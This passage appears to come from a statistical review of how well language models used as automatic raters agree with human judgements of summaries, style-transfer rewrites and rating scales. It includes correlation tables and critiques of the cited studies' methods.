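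The human ratings are less noisy. The researchers gave 787 people a qualification test and admitted the 167 whose scores correlated with an expert's at 0.65 or higher on every aspect. They later excluded anyone whose scores drifted too far from the other annotators'. Agreement between annotators (alpha) was between 0.70 and 0.84, so the models had more consistent ratings to match than SummEval's crowd workers or even its experts would have provided on relevance. The models could also compare the six summaries directly, as the annotators did, instead of scoring each one alone.

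The human-written summary makes the ranking easier, because the annotators ranked it above each model's summary 66% to 90% of the time. If they had always put it first, a rater that also put it first and ordered the other five at random would average a tau of 0.33. The table can't show how well the models rank the five machine-written summaries against each other, which is what someone choosing between two models needs to know.

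The figures for each aspect also depend partly on the overall ranking, which the researchers used to break ties. Every model's scores contained ties because six summaries can't all receive different scores on a five-point scale. A model that ranked the summaries well overall would therefore get better figures on every aspect.

Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues also report how often each model preferred the same summary in a pair as most of the annotators did. These percentages range from 71.5% to 84.2%, which is lower than expected from the taus. Without ties, a tau of 0.72 means that 86% of pairs are in the same order. Gemini 3.1 Pro has that tau for faithfulness, but its pairwise agreement is 73.4%. The two measures can differ because the tau is based on the annotators' average scores and the percentage on their majority preference, and ties may account for more of the difference. The percentages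 are the safer guide to how often a model will pick the summary that people prefer.

The models and the annotators reached the same main conclusion, that the human-written summaries were better. When the researchers left out each model's ratings of its own summaries, the models preferred the human-written ones in 70% to 95% of comparisons. The models and annotators diverged on coherence, where the differences were smaller. The annotators scored both GPT-5.4's and Claude Opus 4.6's summaries higher on coherence than the human-written ones, by 0.13 to 0.25 points. The other models also scored Claude's summaries higher, by 0.12 points, but scored GPT-5.4's 0.02 points lower than the human-written ones. The models rated many more texts than the annotators did, which may explain some of the disagreement. Still, Shen and colleagues had warned about this kind of reversal between summaries of nearly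 equal quality.

In the dataset of research papers, Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues measured faithfulness with automatic checks that split each summary into claims and looked for support in the paper. The human-written summaries scored 0.689, below the models' average of 0.741. The human writers had often added background that was true but not in the paper. When the checks could also use evidence from the web, the human score rose to about the level of the other datasets.

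SummEval defines a summary as consistent only if the source supports every claim, so by that definition the human-written summaries should have been rated lower than the models'. But annotators rated them 0.37 points more faithful in a sample of 24 of these papers, and the models used as raters also favoured them. Perhaps both gave credit for accurate background. Or perhaps both rated a generally better summary higher on every aspect, as SummEval's crowd workers seem to have done. If so, people and models could agree closely about faithfulness without either checking the claims carefully. The automatic checks can also make mistakes, so they don't settle the matter.

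### Longer documents

A news article in SummEval takes a minute or two to read, but checking a summary of a government report requires finding the relevant passages in a much longer text. *LLM-ReSum* (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested three open models of 7 to 32 billion parameters on seven datasets, including summaries of 17 arXiv papers and 17 US government reports. Twelve older systems had written the summaries, and three experts had judged each sentence for factual consistency and relevance. The models rated whole summaries from 1 to 5 and briefly explained each score.

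The table shows Kendall's tau with the experts' ratings. The last row is the best result from any conventional metric, meaning one that doesn't use a prompted language model.

| Rater | Papers, accuracy | Papers, coverage | Reports, accuracy | Reports, coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.12 | 0.48 | 0.52 | −0.06 |
| Linkbricks 32B | 0.34 | 0.15 | 0.66 | −0.14 |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.04 | 0.26 | 0.00 | −0.31 |
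| Best conventional metric | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.58 |

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that language models have fundamental trouble with documents of about 27,000 words, but the documents are probably much shorter. *LLM-ReSum* also gives SummEval's articles an average length of 2,160 words, whereas Cong and colleagues found that the longest has 540. The figures look like counts of characters, which would make the papers and reports roughly 4,500 words long. All three models can read that much text at once, so the trouble is unlikely to come from a lack of space in the prompt. Length also can't be the whole explanation, because the 32-billion-parameter model did well at rating the accuracy of summaries of the government reports, which were as long as the papers.

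Chance may explain many of the models' results in the table. The values and their significance levels are consistent with correlations between the average scores of the 12 systems, not between scores for individual summaries. With only 12 systems, a rater scoring at random would get a tau between about −0.43 and 0.43 in 95% of cases. Most of the models' results fall in that range, so they provide little evidence of skill, but they don't prove that the models lack it.

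The comparison with conventional metrics is also biased against the models, because the last row shows the best of 20 versions of 14 metrics, chosen separately for each column. With that many candidates, one is likely to do well by luck. The 0.70 for the accuracy of the papers comes from SummaC, a program that tests whether the source's sentences imply those of the summary. This score is more credible than the others because SummaC was also the best conventional metric for consistency on SummEval.

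The difference between averages and individual summaries also explains much of the models' apparent failure on social media posts. The three models' taus for consistency on SummEval were between 0.53 and 0.78, but their taus for the accuracy of summaries of Reddit posts were between 0.20 and 0.35. The SummEval figures appear to compare the averages of 16 systems, while the Reddit figures must cover thousands of individual summaries, since even a tau of 0.05 is statistically significant there. Combined ratings from the three models achieved a perfect tau of 1.00 on summaries of patents, but this result also calls for caution because it seems to rest on the order of only five systems.

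Evidence on how well the strongest models rate summaries of long texts is more indirect. In Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues' study, five models rated summaries of research papers for informativeness. They scored human-written summaries higher than model-written ones, by 0.18 points for the shortest third of the papers and 0.54 points for the longest third. Language models may write worse summaries of long papers, but because the ratings also came from models, the wider gap could instead reflect how they judge summaries of texts that are harder to check.

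## How closely do models match people on style transfer?

A rewritten sentence takes seconds to read, but its content preservation is hard to rate because the rater has to ignore every change that the new style required and mark down all the others. Conventional metrics can't distinguish between these two kinds of change, yet for several years they appeared to match human ratings about as well as language models did.

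### First tests with ChatGPT

*Multidimensional Evaluation for Text Style Transfer Using ChatGPT* (Lai, Toral and Nissim, 2023) used 80 sentences, half formal and half informal. Eight systems and one person had rewritten each sentence in the opposite style, which gave 720 rewrites with human ratings. Each prompt contained a sentence and all its rewrites, and ChatGPT scored each rewrite from 0 to 100 on one aspect and explained the score. The table gives Kendall's tau between ChatGPT's scores and the human ratings over all the rewrites.

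| Aspect | Direction | ChatGPT | Best conventional metric | Between annotators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content preservation | To formal | 0.483 | 0.480 | 0.480 |
| Content preservation | To informal | 0.606 | 0.585 | 0.506 |
| Style strength | To formal | 0.472 | 0.590 | 0.440 |
| Style strength | To informal | 0.166 | 0.101 | 0.019 |
| Fluency | To formal | 0.523 | 0.377 | 0.468 |
| Fluency | To informal | 0.352 | 0.267 | 0.300 |

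ChatGPT had the highest correlation in five of the six rows. In one of those five, style strength for informal rewrites, the annotators hardly agreed with each other, so ChatGPT had almost no shared judgement to match. People seem to have a much clearer common idea of formal English than of informal English.

ChatGPT did less well on content when Lai and colleagues compared only rewrites of the same sentence, the comparison that matters for picking the best one. It reached 0.559, while BLEURT, a similarity metric trained on human ratings, reached 0.655. One likely reason is that ChatGPT's scores were inconsistent. Two systems produced the same rewrite, "That way you can still go by your last name", and ChatGPT gave one copy 90 for content and the other 100. Its explanation for the 90 was that a comma after "way" would help readability, which is a matter of fluency. Its explanation for the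 100 described the wording as different from the original, although only the capital letter and the final punctuation had changed.

ChatGPT also did better with a separate prompt for each aspect than with one prompt for all three. With the combined prompt, tau fell from 0.543 to 0.487 for content and by about 0.05 for style and fluency. But the combined prompt also included the long guidelines written for the human annotators, so the extra text, the extra ratings or both could have caused the drop.

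### Eleven ways of asking

Ostheimer and colleagues moved from formality to sentiment, using the 732 Yelp rewrites that Mir and colleagues' annotators had rated. They wrote 11 prompts for each aspect. Some asked for a score from 0 to 1 and others for a score from 1 to 5, with or without fractions. They then combined the answers by "prompt ensembling", which means putting every score on the same range and taking the average:

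ensemble score = average over prompts of (score − lowest possible) / (highest possible − lowest possible)

A 4 on a 1-to-5 scale becomes 0.75, and a 0.65 on a 0-to-1 scale stays the same, so their average is 0.70. The table shows Spearman's rho between the ensemble scores and the human ratings for the largest version of each model. InstructGPT here is text-davinci-003, which Chiang and Lee had used to rate stories.

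| Rater | Style strength | Content preservation | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 0.574 | 0.404 | 0.571 |
| Falcon 40B | 0.307 | 0.262 | 0.476 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.178 | 0.271 | 0.599 |
| Best conventional metric | 0.497 | 0.420 | 0.232 |

InstructGPT's ensemble did at least as well as its best single prompt on every aspect. Ensembling helped Llama 2 less consistently, because some of its prompts worked far better than others. The main practical advantage of an ensemble is that a researcher doesn't need human ratings to choose a single prompt, though each rating takes 11 requests.

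The wording of the prompts mattered less than one might expect. As printed in the paper, InstructGPT's best prompt for content is a question about how much sentence S2 preserves the content of S2, so a literal answer would always be the top score. Either the misprint is only in the paper, or InstructGPT's ratings did not depend on a literal reading of the question.

Ostheimer and colleagues also treated InstructGPT's 11 prompts as 11 raters and calculated Cronbach's alpha, a measure of how well a set of raters or test items hang together. It was 0.99 for all three aspects. If the prompts' scores vary by similar amounts, then

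α = *k r* / [1 + (*k* − 1) *r*]

where *k* is the number of prompts and *r* the average correlation between two of them. With 11 prompts, an alpha of 0.99 implies an *r* of about 0.90. This also limits what ensembling can do. Averaging 11 prompts that correlate at 0.90 raises a typical prompt's correlation with people by only about 5%, for example from 0.547 to 0.574, and adding more prompts would bring almost nothing.

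The alpha shows that the ratings are stable across prompts, but they can still be wrong. Content preservation had the same alpha as the other two aspects, yet its correlation with the human ratings was only 0.404. If a model treats a change of opinion as a loss of content, it will probably make that mistake under all 11 prompts, so the mistake won't lower the alpha.

### Why did similarity metrics do so well?

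METEOR, the conventional metric that slightly beat InstructGPT on content, matches words between two texts, including synonyms and different forms of the same word. BLEU, another common metric, counts the words and phrases that two texts share. BERTScore compares words using the numerical representations that a language model gives them in context, so it can match paraphrases.

Researchers often use these metrics to compare a rewrite with its original. Any difference lowers the score, even one the new style requires, and a system that copies the original unchanged gets a perfect score. A language model can at least be told to ignore the change of style, so it ought to do better.

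Pauli, Augenstein and Assent (2025), in *A Meta-Evaluation of Style and Attribute Transfer Metrics*, suspected that the test data obscured the difference. In the output of existing systems, successful rewrites might happen to stay closer to the original than failed ones. The amount of change would then predict the loss of content, and a metric that measured only change would appear to work well.

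To separate the two, they needed rewrites that change a lot and lose nothing, and rewrites that change little and get something wrong. One of their examples starts from the headline "President of China lunches with Brazilian President", which has to become more positive:

- **Faithful rewrite:** "The Great Presidents of China and Brazilian strengthen important ties over lunch."
- **Rewrite with an error:** "The President of China enjoys lunches with the Brazilian first lady."

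The second rewrite has the wrong person at the lunch but keeps six of the original's seven words, including the phrase "President of China". The faithful rewrite keeps only three (of, China, Brazilian), because "Presidents" and "lunch" are different forms of the words in the original. A metric that counts exact matches will therefore give a higher score to the rewrite with the error. The example is imperfect because the original headline doesn't mention strengthening ties, and a strict rater could count that as an invented claim.

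### The planted-error test

Pauli and colleagues built a set of 500 rewrites on this plan, two for each original. They wrote 100 by hand, which change sentiment or remove toxic language. GPT-4o-mini produced the other 400, which make headlines catchier, emails more polite, requests more persuasive and casual sentences more formal. To create the errors, they or the model swapped, dropped or added a piece of information. Three crowd workers rated every rewrite from 1 ("very poor") to 5 ("very good"), and they agreed fairly well on content (alpha = 0.768).

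The researchers compared conventional metrics with Llama 3, which they prompted to score meaning and style separately from 1 to 5. They say they used the 70-billion-parameter version, but an appendix names an 8-billion one. The table gives Pearson's *r* with the human content ratings. The first column of figures is an average over five existing datasets, and the second is an average over three.

| Rater | Existing system outputs | Rewrites by people | Planted errors |
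|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.82 |
| BERTScore | 0.69 | 0.45 | 0.11 |
| BLEURT | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.29 |
| Embedding similarity | 0.62 | 0.46 | 0.01 |
| METEOR | 0.56 | 0.33 | −0.07 |
| BLEU | 0.57 | 0.33 | −0.17 |

BERTScore did better than Llama on existing system outputs, but it was nearly useless on the planted errors, where BLEU tended to score the wrong rewrites higher. Llama also did best on rewrites by people, who can change a sentence thoroughly without damaging it.

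The set deliberately pairs large changes with preserved content, so a similarity metric was bound to do badly on it, and the 0.11 doesn't estimate how BERTScore performs on ordinary output. The result shows that BERTScore's earlier success depended on the kind of rewrites in the data. Someone testing a new system that paraphrases more freely can't assume the old correlation still holds.

The same design could also favour a model that rewards large changes to the text, which is a real concern for the sentiment headlines. BLEU correlated with people's ratings at −0.82 there, so reversing its scores would give 0.82, slightly better than Llama's 0.80, without checking any facts. On the four parts that GPT-4o-mini wrote, however, BLEU's correlations were between −0.05 and −0.21 and Llama's were between 0.84 and 0.90, so Llama must have been detecting the errors in those parts. A cleaner test would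 include both large and small changes, each with and without an error.

Llama's 0.82 may also be higher than a model would get on errors that arise naturally. Planted errors tend to be clear, such as the wrong person or a missing fact, so the rewrites probably split into good and bad groups, which makes a high correlation easier to reach.

Pauli and colleagues proposed a method of their own that doesn't ask for a number at all. A small model calculates how probable each token of the rewrite is after three different instructions: to rewrite the original in the new style, to paraphrase it, and to repeat it. The content score is

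*C* = average over tokens of log max(*p*(style), *p*(paraphrase), *p*(repeat))

In the headline example, "Great" is fairly likely after an instruction to be more positive, so it barely lowers the score. "First lady" is unlikely after all three instructions and lowers the score more. With an 8-billion-parameter model, this method reached a correlation of 0.57 on the planted errors, well above the similarity metrics but well below Llama's direct ratings. On the sentiment headlines, its correlation was not significantly different from zero.

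Llama's ratings of style strength matched people's less closely than its content ratings did. Their correlation with people's ratings was 0.63 on the new dataset. On the existing datasets, it ranged from 0.25 for making rude arguments appropriate to 0.62 for simplifying text.

### Ratings that rise and fall together

Human ratings of different aspects are often correlated, which complicates all of these comparisons. Pauli and colleagues calculated these correlations in five existing datasets.

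| Task | Style and content | Style and fluency | Fluency and content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formality | 0.387 | 0.692 | 0.705 |
| Simplification by systems | 0.709 | 0.828 | 0.763 |
| Simplification by people | 0.471 | 0.673 | 0.592 |
| Making arguments appropriate | 0.103 | 0.673 | −0.015 |
| Sentiment (Yelp) | −0.342 | not reported | not reported |

Two opposing effects may explain these correlations. A good rewrite tends to be good in every way, which raises the correlations, but a large change of style puts the content at risk, which lowers the correlation between style and content. Raters who form a general impression and let it influence every score, as SummEval's crowd workers seem to have done, would also produce positive correlations.

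A rater can therefore appear to judge content while judging something else. On the formality data, a rater who gave the annotators' fluency scores as content scores would correlate with the annotators' content ratings at 0.705, not far below BERTScore (0.80) and Llama (0.84). On the Yelp data, a rater who scored only how little the style had changed would reach 0.342 for content, compared with 0.36 for Llama's content ratings.

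A researcher can check whether a model separates content from fluency and style by correlating its content scores with the existing human scores for all three. If the model's content scores follow the human fluency scores as closely as they follow the human content scores, the model probably isn't separating content from fluency.

### Is sentiment a style?

Sentiment is the only task in the table where better style was associated with worse content, as one would expect if the annotators sometimes treated the opinion itself as content.

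Linguists don't normally call sentiment a style, since changing a text's sentiment usually contradicts the original. Researchers include it because they define style by the data, as whatever attribute a system has to change while keeping the rest. Pauli and colleagues therefore use the broader term "attribute", and Ostheimer and colleagues acknowledge that sentiment can count as either style or content.

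What counts as content can be unclear even when the prompt is explicit. Mukherjee, Ojha and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Text Style Transfer Evaluation*, give a sample prompt in which "so he can charge a bloody fortune for them" becomes "so he can charge a fair amount of money for them". The rater must consider only the information in the sentences and ignore differences in sentiment. But the high price is both the information and the complaint, so the rewrite should get a 5 for content if the rater treats the price as sentiment and a much lower score if the rater treats it as information.

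This may be why Llama's content ratings matched people so poorly on the Yelp data, where the correlation was 0.36, compared with 0.61 to 0.84 on the four other sets of system outputs. Small changes to the prompt lowered it to as little as 0.17, while on the planted-error set four versions of the prompt all gave correlations between 0.80 and 0.83. Llama did not have this problem with the sentiment headlines, where the errors concerned people and events rather than the opinion. But the Yelp rewrites also come from older systems that often produced nonsense, and people may disagree with a model about how much content a garbled sentence keeps.

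Results on sentiment don't reliably predict results on other styles. Lai and colleagues likewise warn that their findings on formality may not carry over to sentiment.

### GPT-4 on rewrites by language models

Most of the Yelp and formality rewrites come from systems that are now obsolete. Mukherjee and colleagues used rewrites by GPT-3.5, Llama 2, Mistral and BART, an older model they had trained for the task. The tasks were sentiment transfer in English, Hindi and Bengali, and detoxification (removing toxic language) in English and Hindi. GPT-4 and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B rated each rewrite from 1 to 5.

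GPT-4's ratings of style strength agreed closely with people's. Spearman's rho was between 0.81 and 0.84 for sentiment in the three languages, and 0.72 and 0.74 for detoxification. GPT-4's yes-or-no answers on whether the sentiment had changed correlated with the human ratings nearly as well, at 0.78 to 0.83. Most rewrites had probably either succeeded or failed outright, which is easier to judge than degrees of formality. Llama's 1-to-5 ratings barely correlated with the human ratings, at −0.15 to 0.18.

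For content, how GPT-4 compares with similarity metrics depends on which correlation coefficient is used. The table compares GPT-4 with the best of 16 metrics for each task.

| Task | Pearson, GPT-4 | Pearson, best metric | Spearman, GPT-4 | Spearman, best metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, English | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.36 | 0.31 |
| Sentiment, Hindi | 0.39 | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.35 |
| Sentiment, Bengali | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
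| Detoxification, English | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.31 | 0.21 |
| Detoxification, Hindi | 0.46 | 0.62 | 0.42 | 0.45 |

A metric has the highest correlation with human ratings in every comparison when measured by Pearson's *r*, but GPT-4 has the highest in four out of five when measured by Spearman's rho. A few rewrites that lost nearly all their content could explain this, because extreme scores can dominate Pearson's *r* but count only as ranks in Spearman's rho. A metric could then do well on Pearson's *r* by separating those rewrites from the rest, while GPT-4 ranked the rest slightly better. Choosing the best of 16 metrics after seeing the results also favours the metrics somewhat.

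GPT-4's fluency ratings correlated with people's at about 0.40 for sentiment transfer and only 0.13 to 0.17 for detoxification. InstructGPT, an older model, had reached 0.571 on the Yelp data. The likely reason for GPT-4's lower correlations is that the sentences differed little in fluency, since language models rarely write ungrammatical ones. GPT-4 is unlikely to be a worse judge of English than InstructGPT.

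### Detoxification in nine languages

*Evaluating Text Style Transfer* (Protasov, Babakov and colleagues, 2025), a larger study of detoxification, found a similar division between the aspects. It used rewrites from 20 systems in nine languages. Native speakers had made simpler judgements than 1-to-5 ratings: whether the meaning was preserved, whether the rewrite was fluent, partly fluent or not fluent, and which of the two texts was more toxic.

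Six prompted models, including DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.1 mini, generally matched human ratings of fluency and toxicity better than conventional metrics did. The main fluency metric clearly beat them only in Amharic and Chinese, and the toxicity classifier only in Chinese. On content, however, the highest correlations in six of the nine languages came from an embedding-based metric that compares the rewrite with both the toxic original and a version written by a person.

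Protasov and colleagues explain this by describing content preservation as a matching problem, which suits embeddings. The planted-error test suggests that embedding metrics may instead be measuring how much a rewrite changes the sentence. Detoxifying a sentence often takes only a word or two, so a rewrite that changes much more has probably damaged the meaning. This shortcut fails on the planted errors in detoxified sentences, where BERTScore's correlation was −0.07 and Llama's was 0.72.

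In five languages, similarity to the toxic original alone predicted the annotators' judgements better than the combined metric did. Protasov and colleagues suspect that the annotators favoured rewrites that stayed close to the original. If they are right, part of the agreement between metrics and people comes from a shared bias.

Training a model on human judgements helped where prompting had done poorly. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on human judgements of 14 systems and tested it on the other six. The trained model had the highest or nearly the highest correlations for content in seven of the nine languages, and the highest for toxicity in five. However, this approach requires thousands of human judgements for one task, and prompting is supposed to avoid the expense of collecting them.

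### Writing like a particular person

Some recent systems imitate an individual author or combine a personal manner with a requested style. *Do Implicit Personalization and Explicit Styles Conflict?* (2026) compared a language model's style scores with human ones for five models and four target styles, and found a Pearson's *r* of 0.858 and a Spearman's rho of 0.864. These correlations are between apparently 20 pairs of average scores, so the 95% confidence interval for *r* runs from about 0.67 to 0.94. Some of the correlation may also reflect differences in how easy the styles are to achieve rather than differences between the models. The figures support using the rating model to compare systems, but they don't show how far to trust its score for a single text.

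*Evaluating Style-Personalized Text Generation* (2025) tested whether different kinds of metric could recognise a person's style. Style embeddings performed 38.3% worse in the setting where they separated styles least clearly, which involved text from language models, than in the setting where they separated them most clearly. The drop was 26.7% for metrics that count shared words and phrases, and 11.3% for prompted models. Better prompts did not consistently help the models. People also agreed less about style than about content, which made their judgments a less certain standard for evaluating the models.

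Human ratings of authorship need particular care because the annotators don't know the author. In *HyperStyler* (Shin, Jeon and colleagues, 2026), annotators first had to pass a three-question test. For each question, they read five texts by each of two authors and decided which of the two had written another text. Only those who got all three right could take part, although someone who guessed would pass one time in eight. They then judged whether a rewrite or its original was closer to the target author's style. They chose the rewrite 61% of the time for the best system and 47% for GPT-5.4.

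By the automatic measures that Shin and colleagues used on these Reddit posts, GPT-5.4's rewrites moved further from the original author's style than any other system's, but several systems came closer to the target author's style. A model asked how much the style has changed could therefore rank GPT-5.4 first, while annotators asked about similarity to the target author would not.

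## Which rating scale brings models closest to people?

A researcher who writes a rating prompt has to choose the number of points on the scale, the numbers printed on it, and whether raters may use fractions. These choices are easy to confuse. Scales from 1 to 5 and from 3 to 7 both have five points but use different numbers. A scale from 0 to 5 has six points with whole numbers and 51 with one decimal place.

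If the scale had no effect on a rater's opinion of a text, anyone could convert scores between scales with a simple formula:

new score = new lowest + (old score − old lowest) × new range / old range

Scores from 0 to 10 can be converted to a scale from 1 to 5, so that a 7 becomes 1 + 7 × 4/10 = 3.8. This conversion doesn't change correlations, and it doesn't change the ICC or the normalised error if the human scores are converted too. The choice of scale would therefore matter only through rounding. For example, a 7 and an 8 out of 10 (3.8 and 4.2) both round to 4. A larger effect would mean that the numbers in the prompt changed the model's judgement.

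### Scales ending at 5, 10 and 100

Li and colleagues compared scales from 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. All three allowed fractions, so they differed in range but not in how finely a rater could score. Six models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, first rated 5,497 texts from six datasets on every scale. The researchers converted the scores to a common range and calculated the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) between each model's three sets of scores.

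The average ICC was 0.949 for toxicity and 0.958 for moral choices, so the models gave nearly the same judgements on every scale. For SummEval's summaries, it ranged from 0.597 for Mistral 7B to 0.895 for Gemini. Some of that inconsistency may be random, because the models ran at a temperature of 1 and their scores would have varied even on the same scale. The comparison didn't repeat any scale to measure this variation.

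Twelve graduate students then rated 150 of the texts, 25 from each dataset, on all three scales. They left about a week or more between sessions on the same dataset. The table compares the students' average ratings with those of the six models. The error is the normalised mean absolute error.

| Texts | ICC, 0–5 | ICC, 0–10 | ICC, 0–100 | Error, 0–5 | Error, 0–10 | Error, 0–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
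| All 150 | 0.853 | 0.805 | 0.840 | 0.111 | 0.122 | 0.115 |
| Summaries (SummEval) | 0.582 | 0.463 | 0.567 | 0.100 | 0.120 | 0.097 |
| Chatbot answers (MT-Bench) | 0.517 | 0.570 | 0.470 | 0.085 | 0.078 | 0.092 |
| Truthfulness of answers | 0.565 | 0.404 | 0.476 | 0.157 | 0.166 | 0.162 |
| Moral choices | 0.891 | 0.843 | 0.857 | 0.095 | 0.105 | 0.097 |
| Toxicity | 0.862 | 0.832 | 0.834 | 0.130 | 0.147 | 0.152 |
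| Sentence similarity | 0.905 | 0.878 | 0.928 | 0.102 | 0.114 | 0.087 |

Li and colleagues conclude that models agree best with people on the 0-to-5 scale, but the evidence that it is better than the 0-to-100 scale is weak. The overall intraclass correlations (ICCs) for the two scales differ by 0.013, and chance can change an ICC by more than that. When they reran Gemini at four temperatures, its ICC with people on the 0-to-100 scale was 0.766, 0.768, 0.704 and 0.784, with no clear trend.

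The evidence for summaries is even weaker because there were only 25. The approximate 95% confidence interval for the ICC is 0.25 to 0.79 on the 0-to-5 scale and 0.10 to 0.72 on the 0-to-10 scale. Raters scored the same summaries on both scales, so the comparison is somewhat more precise than these intervals suggest, but a few summaries could still change which scale has the higher ICC. The error, however, was slightly lower on the 0-to-100 scale than on the 0-to-5 scale, by the equivalent of 0.015 points out of 5.

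The case against the 0-to-10 scale is stronger, since it had the lowest ICC in five of the six datasets. It had the highest in the sixth, MT-Bench, possibly in part because of the prompts. The printed MT-Bench prompt includes labels for bands of scores, from "Poor" to "Excellent", while the SummEval prompt only specifies which end of the scale is the highest. Such labels might help a model use a longer scale, but the experiment didn't test this.

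The trouble with the 0-to-10 scale may also lie partly with the people. The reliability of the human average was 0.957, 0.941 and 0.953 on the three scales, and that of the models' average was 0.944, 0.950 and 0.947. These figures look alike, but they describe panels of different sizes, and averaging over more raters raises reliability. If *R* is the reliability of the average of *k* raters, the reliability of one rater is

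*R* / [*k* − (*k* − 1)*R*]

For a single person this gives 0.65, 0.57 and 0.63, and for a single model 0.74, 0.76 and 0.75. People agreed with each other less on the 0-to-10 scale than on the others, while models agreed about equally well on all three. Most of the drop came from the six men, whose average had a reliability of 0.904 on the 0-to-5 scale and 0.836 on the 0-to-10 scale. The corresponding figures for the six women were 0.933 and 0.932. In a group this small, one or two people using the 0-to-10 scale unusually could cause such a drop.

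The difference in panel size also affects the comparison of people with models on summaries. On the 0-to-5 scale, the human average had a reliability of 0.930 and the models' average only 0.573. With six people instead of twelve, to match the number of models, the human figure would have been about 0.87, so the models did disagree with each other more than the people did. On truthfulness, though, the human average was more reliable than the models' average (0.881 against 0.820), even though a single person was less reliable than a single model (0.38 against 0.43).

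### The same five points with different numbers

Fujinuma (2025), in *Contrastive Decoding Mitigates Score Range Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, isolated the effect of a scale's numbers by labelling the same five points 0–4, 1–5, 2–6 or 3–7 in a prompt taken from G-Eval. Small open models rated about 1,440 SummEval summaries under each labelling. The table gives Spearman's rho between the models' ratings and human coherence ratings.

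| Model | 0–4 | 1–5 | 2–6 | 3–7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.384 | 0.309 | 0.257 | 0.426 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.245 | 0.370 | 0.355 | 0.349 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.452 | 0.468 | 0.313 | 0.336 |

The margins of error are at most about 0.06, so chance can't explain the largest differences. Adding 1 to every label lowered Qwen2.5 14B's correlation with human ratings by a third, while adding 2 raised Llama's.

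The likely cause is that each model favours certain numbers. On the 2–6 scale, Llama gave mostly 4s and Qwen2.5 7B tended to give 2s. A 4 is a good score on a 1–5 scale but the middle of a 2–6 scale. A model that gives most summaries the same score also can't rank them. On the 3–7 scale, Qwen2.5 14B gave 4.6% of the summaries a score below 3, perhaps because it was still partly using the more familiar 1–5 scale.

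Fujinuma repeated the test for relevance and consistency, which makes nine combinations of model and aspect. The 1–5 scale was best in five of them, 3–7 in three, 0–4 in one and 2–6 in none. The average correlation was 0.41 for 1–5, 0.39 for 0–4, 0.38 for 3–7 and 0.35 for 2–6. The 1–5 scale is therefore the best default for a researcher with no human ratings to test on, though it won't be the best scale for every model.

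The effect also depends on the task. On BigGen-Bench, a benchmark of varied language tasks, Qwen2.5 14B's correlation with human ratings stayed between 0.489 and 0.517 regardless of the labels used.

### Subtracting a smaller model's bias

Models from the same family tend to favour the same numbers, and Fujinuma used this to correct the scores. The method, contrastive decoding, uses a main model and a smaller assistant from the same family. For each possible score it calculates

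log *p*(main) − λ log *p*(assistant)

and picks the score with the highest result. The weight λ sets how strongly the assistant's preferences count against a score. In this invented example with λ = 0.5, both models favour 2 on a 0–4 scale. The last column shows the same quantity without the logarithm, *p*(main) / *p*(assistant)^λ.

| Score | Main model | Assistant | Adjusted value |
|---|---|---|---|
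| 2 | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.54 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.89 |
| 4 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.47 |

The main model alone would answer 2. The adjusted answer is 3, because the assistant's much stronger preference for 2 suggests that both models are biased toward that number regardless of the summary.

With a 3-billion-parameter assistant, Qwen2.5 14B's average correlation for coherence over the four scales rose from 0.392 to 0.438. Nearly all of the gain came from scales on which it had done badly. The correlation rose from 0.313 to 0.426 on 2–6 and from 0.336 to 0.398 on 3–7. On 1–5 it rose only from 0.468 to 0.470, so anyone able to use that scale would have gained almost nothing from the method.

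With a 1-billion-parameter assistant, Llama 3.1 8B improved from 0.309 to 0.390 on the 1–5 scale, still below the 0.426 it reached on 3–7 without correction. The method also lowered some scores. Qwen2.5 7B's average for relevance fell from 0.371 to 0.299. When Fujinuma gave Qwen2.5 14B a 7-billion-parameter assistant, its coherence correlation on 1–5 fell to 0.282, presumably because the larger assistant was often right and the method penalised its correct answers.

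Contrastive decoding also needs human ratings. Fujinuma chose λ and the assistant model's temperature separately for each scale, using the human scores for 10% of the articles. A researcher who has those ratings could instead use them to pick the best scale, and would then need only one model.

### Finer scales and newer models

In October 2026, Vaugrante and Hagendorff tested ten recent reasoning models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.7 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro. The models rated 501 single sentences for sentiment and 521 for toxicity, so the results apply more to rating style strength than to rating summaries. Ten people had rated each sentiment sentence and 15 had rated each toxicity sentence, always from 1 to 7. Each model used four scales and three prompts of different lengths, which makes 120 combinations of model, scale and prompt for each task. The researchers converted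 every score to the 1–7 scale.

| Scale given to the model | Error, sentiment | Error, toxicity | Average bias, sentiment | Average bias, toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7, whole numbers | 0.41 | 0.61 | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| −3 to 3, whole numbers | 0.42 | 0.73 | 0.08 | 0.31 |
| 0 to 1, two decimals | 0.32 | 0.56 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 0 to 100, whole numbers | 0.33 | 0.54 | 0.06 | 0.11 |

Error is the mean absolute error, and bias is the absolute value of the mean signed error. Across both tasks, the two finer scales had an average error of 0.44 points, compared with 0.55 for the two coarser ones.

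Most of the finer scales' advantage over the 1–7 scale is probably due to rounding. The average of 10 or 15 human ratings usually falls between two whole numbers, so even the closest whole-number answer would miss it by about a quarter of a point. If the models' errors are roughly bell-shaped, rounding would raise the errors on the 0-to-100 scale from 0.33 to about 0.40 for sentiment and from 0.54 to about 0.59 for toxicity, close to the 0.41 and 0.61 measured on the 1–7 scale. The finer scales may therefore have made the models' answers more precise without improving their judgements. Averaging several whole-number answers should bring much of the same benefit, if the answers vary.

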